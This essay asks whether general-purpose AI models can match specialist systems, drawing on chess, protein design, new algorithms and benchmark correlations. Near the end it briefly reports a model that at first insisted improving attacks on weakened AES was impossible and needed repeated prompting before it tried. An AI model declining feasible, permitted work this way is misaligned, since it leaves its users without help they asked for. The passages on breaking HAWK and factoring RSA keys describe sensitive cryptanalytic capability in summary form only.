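Carlsen is not the best chess player if engines are included. His highest FIDE rating was 2882, about 820 points below Stockfish's rating. Taken at face value, that gap means he would expect to score about one point in 110 games against it. If "good at everything" means being the best at every task, then no person qualifies, because engines are better at chess.

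But Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that Carlsen is not "objectively good" at chess. Stockfish's ability to beat him does not make it an objective standard. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play, and a future engine might make it look weak too. Checkers does have an objective standard, because Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. No specialist can beat a player who plays perfectly, so in such games a generalist could be as good as any specialist.

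The example also doesn't show that Carlsen is incompetent, since he can beat almost anyone, teach the game and explain his decisions. That is enough for nearly every purpose except beating engines. Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be about 750 rating points weaker than Carlsen at his peak, but it would still be an adequate opponent for most amateurs. Ratings don't show whether it would also be an adequate coach.

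The example also doesn't show that an AI system must specialise. Carlsen is limited by the speed and memory of a human brain. AlphaZero, which also surpassed human players, used the same algorithm for three games. People also wrote Stockfish, even though they can't play like it.

### When the model can call or write an engine

A language model that is allowed to run programs can run Stockfish, which is free, and play at its level as long as it passes on the position and the move correctly. A general system can match the best specialist in any domain where that specialist is an available program, though slightly more slowly. A whole system therefore has a better chance than a single network of meeting even the strict standard of being unbeaten.

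Queen, a chess model from Princeton, combines a small language model with a specialist network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) describes how the language model reads the network's output, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Queen is rated 2697, and the Leela network alone is rated 2987. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The language model adds explanations, but nearly all of Queen's playing strength comes from the specialist network.

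Queen counts as one competent system for someone who wants a strong opponent that gives explanations. But it provides little evidence about shared structure, because its knowledge of chess is in a component that other people trained for chess. The same is true of a model that calls Stockfish.

Having a model write its own game engine is a better test of what the model itself can do. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025), a language model turned a game's written rules and examples of play into a program that listed the legal moves, worked out their effects and recognised the end of the game. A standard search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. For games with hidden cards or pieces, the model also wrote code to estimate what the player could not see.

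The researchers compared the written programs with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly in ten games. The programs did as well or better in nine. The researchers had invented four of the games, so the model could not have copied an existing engine for those. It did have a standard search method to work with, which is a form of shared structure because it works in any game whose rules a computer can run.

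CodeClash, a test from late 2025, has models improve their game-playing programs over many rounds. In a comment under salkahfi's 2026 forum post, *Advancing AI Benchmarking with Game Arena*, a CodeClash developer gives the example of a poker program written by Claude playing against one written by GPT. In one of the games, the leading model lost every round to a program written by a human expert. Models have become much better programmers since then, so the result is weak evidence of what they could write now.

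Writing a program like this should count as the competence of one system, at least if the model wrote it itself and can do the same for other games, even though each program may be useless outside its own game. The agent that wrote a separate SAT solver for each family of formulas is a similar case. The approach works best when the rules are simple enough to write down and fast enough to run. In a video game known only from its screen, a model would first have to discover how the game responds to its actions. MuZero and DreamerV3 learn this through long experience of each game.

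## Proteins: a specialist's success and a generalist's attempt

Physicists know the rules that govern a protein, but a computer takes far too long to simulate folding with them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and most chains fold into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A simulation moves the atoms in steps of about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs about 500 billion steps. Folding was long a common example of a problem too hard for computers.

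### The argument that folding is intractable

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern examines a version of this argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard. Even its fastest and least accurate methods need work that grows with the square of the problem's size, and he added that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. He suggested that designing minds might be similar. If the effort grows with the square of the intelligence required, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers can build one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own intelligence.

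Naam was arguing against sudden self-improvement, not against a single AI for everything. But he started from the same premise as the five-step argument, that the problems that matter have no quick methods.

Mathematical results gave the folding example some support. In the simplest model, amino acids either avoid water or don't, and the chain lies on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold puts as many water-avoiding amino acids as possible next to each other. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is at least as hard as SAT, and Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

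As with SAT, these proofs concern the worst case, and they rely on artificial chains that encode other hard problems. Real proteins fold by themselves, often in less than a second, so they can't be trying an exponential number of shapes. Either natural chains are easy cases, or they settle into a good shape that isn't the best possible. A predictor only has to find the shape the molecule actually takes.

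Gwern lists several ways around this kind of hardness. One is to accept an approximate answer. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is also hard, but researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the optimum. Another is to give up generality and fit the method to the data it will be used on. The second is awkward for anyone who hopes for a generalist, because a method may predict natural proteins well by using facts that are true only of natural proteins.

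### What AlphaFold exploits

AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure predictor, does use such facts. Most proteins have relatives in other species, with nearly the same shape but a different sequence of amino acids. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch and carry opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 12, the two repel each other and the protein works less well, unless another mutation reverses the charge at position 80. Over millions of years, the proteins that survive tend to have opposite charges at these positions. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions, and comparing many relatives shows which pairs change together and so probably touch. Enough of these contacts nearly determine the fold, much as a list of distances between towns nearly determines a map.

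But if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Before AlphaFold, researchers had developed statistical methods for separating direct from indirect links. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, learned to interpret these patterns by training on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured. It works in three stages.

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up.
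2. It estimates how each pair of positions is related, and refines these estimates together with the aligned sequences. It also compares positions three at a time, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.
3. It converts the estimates into coordinates for the atoms, feeds the result back in for further refinement, and estimates how reliable each part is.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating folding at any stage. It doesn't predict the path the chain takes to reach that shape, so the path could be computationally irreducible even though a shortcut can predict the final shape.

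DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Newer specialist systems such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules.

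Prediction is much weaker where a protein has no fixed shape. When DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, only 58% of the amino acid positions had a confident prediction. Many of the others lie in disordered regions, which a single structure can't properly describe because they stay flexible or take on a shape only when they attach to another molecule.

AlphaFold 2 was also substantially less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Artificial proteins are a partial exception, because their designers usually choose very regular shapes.

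AlphaFold is also weak at predicting proteins that switch between two folds. In 2024, Chakravarty and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The predictions captured the switch for 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of the seven outside it. Some of the successes therefore seem to come from memorized training data rather than a general ability to predict how proteins move.

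### Accurate by whose standard?

Wolfram attributes the success of protein prediction to neural networks finding pockets of reducibility. He also suggests that human criteria of success make the task easier. This fits his general view that machine learning is good at getting things "roughly right" but not at getting the details right. If people require only that a predicted shape look right, a prediction can meet that standard despite many small errors.

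The first part of his interpretation fits the evidence well, since comparing related proteins takes far less work than simulating the atoms. The second part is harder to defend. An error of 0.96 ångströms is smaller than the width of an atom, so the predictions met a much stricter standard than looking right. Terwilliger and colleagues later compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures measured from crystals and found a median difference of about 1.0 ångström. Two measurements of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by about 0.6 ångströms, so AlphaFold was only slightly less accurate than a good experiment.

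Wolfram has a better case if "criteria" includes the choice of what to measure. The CASP figure is a median, and it leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The contest also uses mostly proteins that hold still enough to measure. So the standard measures distances strictly but captures little of disorder, movement or the path of folding, which may be where most of the irreducibility is.

### A general-purpose model designs binders

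AlphaFold can't write an essay or play chess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes an attempt at protein work with a model that can do both. The main laboratory test was of design, which is roughly the reverse of prediction. A designer chooses a shape that should do a particular job and then looks for a sequence that folds into it. Design is easier in one respect, because many answers may work and the designer can stick to simple shapes, while a predictor has to find the one shape that nature produces.

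OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 for minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on another protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein this way. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the work was divided.

1. GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes, using reasoning and ordinary code.
2. SolubleMPNN, a specialist model, chose the amino acids for each shape.
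3. Two other specialists, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered out weak candidates.
4. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made 322 of the designs and tested whether they attached to their targets.

Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Each of the five targets had at least one, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. The tests did not establish whether any of these proteins is safe or has a useful effect in the body, and a medicine would need both.

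For one target, IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this interaction. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this example in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Users can also specify in plain language how many coils a protein should have or which amino acids the binding should bury.

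In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the amino-acid sequences itself, starting from known structures. According to Faisal, the share of designs that bound was 85% for the target MDM2 and 62% for VEGF-A. The median design differed from the original binder at 43% of positions for MDM2 and 50% for VEGF-A, so the new sequences were not close copies. The success rates were higher than in the first experiment, probably because the starting structures came from working binders.

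### How the specialists compare

The obvious comparison for the minibinders is RFdiffusion, a specialist model from 2023 that designs protein shapes. Its developers reported that 19% of their tested designs bound, also across five targets, three of which (IL-7Rα, PD-L1 and TrkA) were the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate was about 11% (35 of 322), with a margin of error from about 8% to 15%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But according to 凤凰网, OpenAI points out that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding.

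Specialist models still controlled the steps that decide success in OpenAI's work, which is why 凤凰网 is sceptical of the achievement. But RFdiffusion's developers divided the work in much the same way, using a separate model, ProteinMPNN, to choose the amino acids and AlphaFold 2 to filter the results. GPT-6.2 therefore did the part of the job that RFdiffusion does, so comparing the two is fairer than it first looks.

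Researchers could make the comparison fairer still by sending shapes from both models through the same filters and laboratory. They could also add simple shapes from a short hand-written program as a control. If many of those bound too, most of the success would be due to SolubleMPNN and the filters.

OpenAI also tested its models on 14 kinds of computational protein task, according to the Japanese site oaoage (*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026). An unreleased model did best on most of them. Results varied greatly from task to task.

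| Task | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole structure from its sequence (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

On the first task, only the internal model beat RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. There are stronger specialists than the ones in the first two rows. AlphaFold 3 reached about 76% on the small-molecule test in 2024, without information about where the molecule attaches. RFdiffusion has successors, including *RFD4-Proteina* from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA. Some of the general models' scores may also reflect memorization, because the test structures were public.

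The last row shows the task that made AlphaFold famous, and the specialist is far ahead. Two structures with a score above about 0.5 usually have the same overall fold, so an average of 0.38 suggests that OpenAI's best model often gets even the overall fold wrong. Being able to design plausible shapes clearly doesn't make it able to predict natural ones.

### When the generalist runs the specialists

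A general-purpose model doesn't have to predict structures itself if it can run a program that does. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this approach in a study published in August 2026. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that Claude received a set of targets and chose which specialist models to install and run. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements had at least one success. Pinching (2026) reports in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* that people had no input into any design decision and that the work took days instead of the weeks or months that human specialists need.

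The 27% can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2's 11%, because the targets, tools and filters were different. It also doesn't show how much Claude added to what the tools could do. A fixed script that ran the same tools with standard settings would be a useful baseline. But someone who needs a binder cares about the result, and one general system went from a list of targets to working proteins.

General-purpose models can also rebuild some specialist tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. Reproducing a published tool is much easier than inventing one, and agents likewise assembled their SAT solvers from known methods. Still, a system that can rebuild tools isn't limited to the ones it comes with.

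OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an intermediate case, GPT‑4b micro, a language model trained specially on proteins. Its training examples included evolutionary context as well as the sequences themselves, which allowed much longer prompts, and these improved the results. Larger models trained on more data also improved predictably, as they do with ordinary text. The same kind of learning algorithm therefore works for both text and proteins, but the resulting network is a specialist, and it relies partly on the same evolutionary record as AlphaFold.

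### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry because capacity is limited, and a narrow system doesn't have to use any of it on unrelated tasks. The results for whole-structure prediction fit this view, but capacity is probably not the reason. AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter network could hold 10,000 networks of that size. More likely, developers have not trained their general models heavily on related protein sequences and measured structures. If they did, they could check whether the model caught up with ESMFold2 and whether it became worse at anything else.

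The design results fit the slogan less well. A network built for general use came within a factor of two of RFdiffusion's success rate in the laboratory, and OpenAI's internal model beat it on a computer test. According to oaoage, the models use mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology when they reason about a design. If so, some of what helps them with proteins is useful in other fields too. But these models were presumably trained on a great deal of protein design research, so their success doesn't show that general knowledge would have been enough.

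There are good practical reasons to use separate networks for folding laundry and predicting proteins. A laundry-folding robot has to react within a fraction of a second, and a larger network that also held knowledge of proteins would slow it down. A protein predictor can take minutes over each answer and doesn't need to control a robot. But a general system could still include both networks and call whichever one the task requires.

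## New algorithms found by general-purpose models in 2026

A general system that runs specialist programs depends on shortcuts that someone has already found. In 2026, general-purpose language models themselves found new shortcuts in mathematics and computing, including some for problems where experts had thought none existed.

### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it. It starts with the smallest and largest numbers, and moves up from the smallest if the total of all three is below zero, or down from the largest if it is above zero. Each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

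All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of junctions in a road network. The textbook method goes through the junctions one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that junction is shorter than the shortest found so far. With n junctions, this takes n³ checks.

Decades of work on both problems had produced only minor speedups. Many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves the assumption for both problems, with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

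Claude found the main algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified it, strengthened it, and worked out more of its consequences. Claude later verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

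The algorithm works roughly like this.

1. Known translations turn both problems into a question about shared neighbours. Imagine two large groups of people, a small number of clubs, and a list of pairs with one person from each group. For each pair on the list, is there a club that both people belong to?
2. A table with a row for each person in the first group and a column for each person in the second would answer all such questions. Fast matrix multiplication can compute the table, but filling in every cell takes at least n² steps.
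3. Fast multiplication works through a branching tree of smaller calculations, many of which contribute to several cells. The new algorithm follows a branch only if a cell on the list needs it. Because the cells share so many calculations, a short enough list leaves much of the tree unused.

The tree comes from work that Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas, without success. They therefore had much of the right idea but lacked a formula that was more than forty years old.

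The savings are tiny, so 3SUM still has no shortcut that saves a great deal of computation. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, ignoring constants. Halving the work would take a list of about 10^376 numbers. The constants are also enormous, and earlier researchers had already saved logarithmic factors, which cut the work by far more than 1.7% at any realistic size.

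But a tiny first gain can grow quickly. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction that gives n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is about 10^-38. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised ε to about 0.014. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also expect better exponents than their own to be found.

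### Faster methods for dozens of problems

A reduction translates one problem into another. Researchers had built many reductions between 3SUM, shortest paths and other problems, mostly to show that the other problems were at least as hard. But if problem A translates into problem B, a fast method for B also solves A. The new algorithm therefore made dozens of problems faster to solve, such as finding the second-shortest route between two places, packing a knapsack of limited capacity and comparing the folded shapes of RNA molecules.

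This is good evidence against the localisation claim within this part of computing. It fits Wolfram's later suggestion that pockets of reducibility form networks, since a method for one problem helped with many that look quite different. However, there is still no comparable improvement for deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, because the original problem reduces to that one but there is no known reduction in the other direction. The technique also did not help with finding four numbers that add up to zero.

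Problems that look almost identical can also differ greatly in how much computation they need. For a square table of numbers, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them together. The permanent is the sum of these products over all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. A computer can find the determinant in a few thousand operations, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so the computer can turn most of the entries into zeros. This method doesn't work for the permanent, which can change when rows are added in this way.

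In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no efficient method for computing the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Changing some signs therefore removes the shortcut, at least for methods built from arithmetic operations.

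### Signals, matrices and networks

The Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Calculating each frequency separately takes about n² steps in total. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half in the same way and combines the results. It takes about n log n steps, and for sixty years nobody improved on that rate of growth.

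In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer steps than the fast Fourier transform (FFT), according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, OpenAI settled how few operations are needed in the standard linear-circuit model, in which a method may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough, and that no method of this type can use fewer. For about a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method needs between a quarter and a fifth as many operations as the FFT, ignoring constant factors. In practice, those factors could easily cancel the gain.

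In August 2026, Google DeepMind lowered the exponent for multiplying two n by n matrices to 2.37117, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI then proved 2.25 is the best possible exponent for arithmetic circuits. He would have begun to suspect this if nobody had improved on 2.25 for a month or so, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. The proof rules out, for arithmetic circuits, the hypothetical n² log n algorithm that Hutter used as an example.

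The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the cheapest set of cables that connects every building on a site, given the cost of each possible cable. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) gave the first method that makes no random choices and always runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of possible cables. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, which they verified, simplified and clarified. The practical gain is again small, because methods that make random choices have solved the problem in linear time on average since the 1990s, and a method from 2000 that makes none was already within a tiny factor of linear time.

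In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for this problem that they proved to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not work out how fast that was. If the new algorithm uses costs only by comparing them, as the usual version of the problem requires, then the 2002 method also runs in linear time, and researchers had the shortcut for 24 years without knowing it.

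### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its public key is a scrambled description of a grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and anyone who can unscramble it can forge signatures.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, and Mythos Preview found a usable one. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives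 the expected running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, because the effort still grows exponentially with key size. HAWK's designers withdrew it. Doubling the key size would restore its strength, but HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

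The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together. The researcher working with them had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies well-known tools more thoroughly (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Cryptography Engineering, 2026).

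Unlike the other results, this one is a large practical shortcut, but it works only against HAWK, not other lattice-based schemes. That fits Hanson's view of code-breaking. But the same model also found attacks on codes with very different designs, though the attacks may be unrelated. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. It also found practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent.

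### Factoring larger numbers with an old method

The factoring records of September 2026 did not need a new algorithm. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and the largest number previously factored from the public RSA challenge had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

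Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number, by the standard estimate for the best known general method. A 1,024-bit key, a size once common on the internet, takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break such keys. This matters far more in practice than the new exponent for 3SUM, although the agents only made the known steps more efficient. Better engineering, like the use of tools, can extend what a system can do without any new shortcut.

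### How well people judge that no shortcut exists

The case against a fast method for 3SUM rested mainly on decades of failed attempts to find one, which is also most of the evidence against a formula for Rule 30. Several problems equivalent to 3SUM added less support than they seemed to. They were not independent tests, because a breakthrough on any one of them would also be a breakthrough on the others, and a single new algorithm led to fast methods for all of them.

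Even assumptions carefully chosen to be safer have turned out to be false. In *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) based hardness results partly on versions of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses that use real numbers instead of integers. In 2026, Vassilevska Williams helped to disprove both versions, using a reduction from that paper.

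Researchers already knew that 3SUM can be solved with surprisingly few comparisons if the work of choosing them isn't counted, which in hindsight was a warning sign. Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that nobody knew of a similar result for satisfiability, the problem that SAT solvers tackle, and suggested that satisfiability might need other techniques.

Three weeks later, OpenAI published a method for satisfiability that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a formula must grow exponentially with its number of variables. The method has no practical value. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

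Experts have also predicted some results correctly. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers have no very large advantage on a broad class of yes/no questions about random data. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) notes that most researchers had not expected such an advantage to exist. Most had also expected the permanent to be hard to compute. On matrix multiplication, many erred in the opposite direction by suspecting that the exponent could fall to 2.

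So experts were often wrong about exact rates of growth, but none of these results gives a large practical speed-up for a problem that people had studied intensively for decades. HAWK was much newer, and far fewer people had studied it. Green argues that even the older problems behind public-key cryptography have had too little attention for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

Models also misjudge what is feasible. One copy of Mythos Preview rejected the key idea for the HAWK attack as infeasible before another copy made it work. When Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best attacks on weakened AES, it at first insisted that this was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend not to try problems they think are unsolvable, and that they need a lot of prompting. The model then reorganised its search around new ideas, and found its attack after three more prompts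 of encouragement and direction.

### One kind of system in several fields

The same kind of system, a large language model, produced all of these new algorithms, though the models came from different companies. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, also mentions a single internal OpenAI model that solved ten open problems, on subjects as far apart as quantum games and the theory of infinite groups. GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced the spanning tree algorithm, apparently belongs to the same generation as the model that designed protein binders.

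Some solutions also used ideas from one field in another. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used advanced number theory to answer a question about points in the plane, and the 3SUM algorithm came out of a task in cryptography. This reuse is more direct evidence against the localisation claim than a long list of successes. If every field needed its own unrelated ideas, a model that knew many fields would have no advantage on a geometry problem over one that knew only geometry.

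It is hard to tell how common such reuse is. OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October, and many readers complained that they were badly written. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a student and still having no intuition for why it worked. People may have to rewrite many of the new proofs before they can tell which techniques the proofs share.

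Companies also have little reason to publish failures. Their announcements seldom give the number of attempts, and ten solved problems would be much more impressive out of twenty attempts than out of ten thousand. Anthropic is unusually open in reporting that its first runs on AES found nothing and that its gains on several other ciphers were less than tenfold.

All these results are in mathematics and computing, where a model can easily test many ideas and a proof checker or a working attack can show whether the answer is right. Even there, checking can take longer than discovery. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Testing a new idea in medicine may require years of trials.

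## Whether scores in unrelated domains rise together

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, record the failures that a list of announced discoveries leaves out. They cover subjects from chemistry to coding. If a model's competence were a set of unrelated shortcuts, its chemistry score would not help predict its coding score.

### From a table of scores to one factor

Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation near 1 means models with high scores on one test also have high scores on the other, 0 means the scores are unrelated, and a negative value means models good at one test tend to be bad at the other. The psychologist Charles Spearman did this in 1904 with people's scores on mental tests. The correlations were positive, a pattern psychologists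 call the positive manifold, and he proposed a single underlying ability, g, to explain it.

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in the table a single number per model can capture. It first rescales the scores on each test to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, where the squared weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between tests.

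Suppose there are three tests, in maths, coding and law, and every pair has a correlation of 0.7. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal. The variance of the three scores added together is the three separate variances plus twice the correlation of each pair:

3 + 2 × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 7.2.

If the three weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, each weight is 1/√3. Multiplying the scores by this weight divides the variance of their sum by 3, which gives an eigenvalue of 2.4. The tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.4 / 3 = 80% of it. If the tests were unrelated, each component would account for a third.

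These percentages measure how much models differ, not how good they are. A test that every model fails has no variance, so it drops out of the analysis. So the first component can be very large even if there are domains where no model is competent.

### What the studies found

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three separate factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. In Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's 2024 analysis of about 100 models, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance.

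The largest sample is from Ilić and Gignac (2024), who used 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. Ilić and Gignac thought the models' scores reflected acquired knowledge and skill more than an ability to solve new problems.

Krakauer analysed 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he divided models by release date and used four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. He interprets this as specialisation developing underneath the general factor. But the later group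 contains only four models, and by a rough calculation, random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component of about 60%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated correlations between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This suggests that a model's ranking on one benchmark predicts its ranking in other categories only a little less well than in the same category.

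Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a broader analysis, finds that the first component explains only about half the variance. All the benchmarks have similar, positive weights in it. This figure is hard to compare with the others because Epoch used only benchmarks created since 2023 and had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. It also depends on the number of tests. If all the correlations were 0.7, the first component would explain 80% of the variance with three tests and 71% with 30.

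### One index for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines these scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. Leaving aside guessing and errors in the benchmark, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is at 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150.

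Epoch also publishes scores for single domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering. A maths score of 170 means that Astra did as well on maths as Epoch would expect of a model with 170 points overall. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 for software engineering, so the two leading models have different strengths. But Astra's maths and software engineering scores are only six points apart, much less than the 16 points by which Astra exceeds GPT-5.

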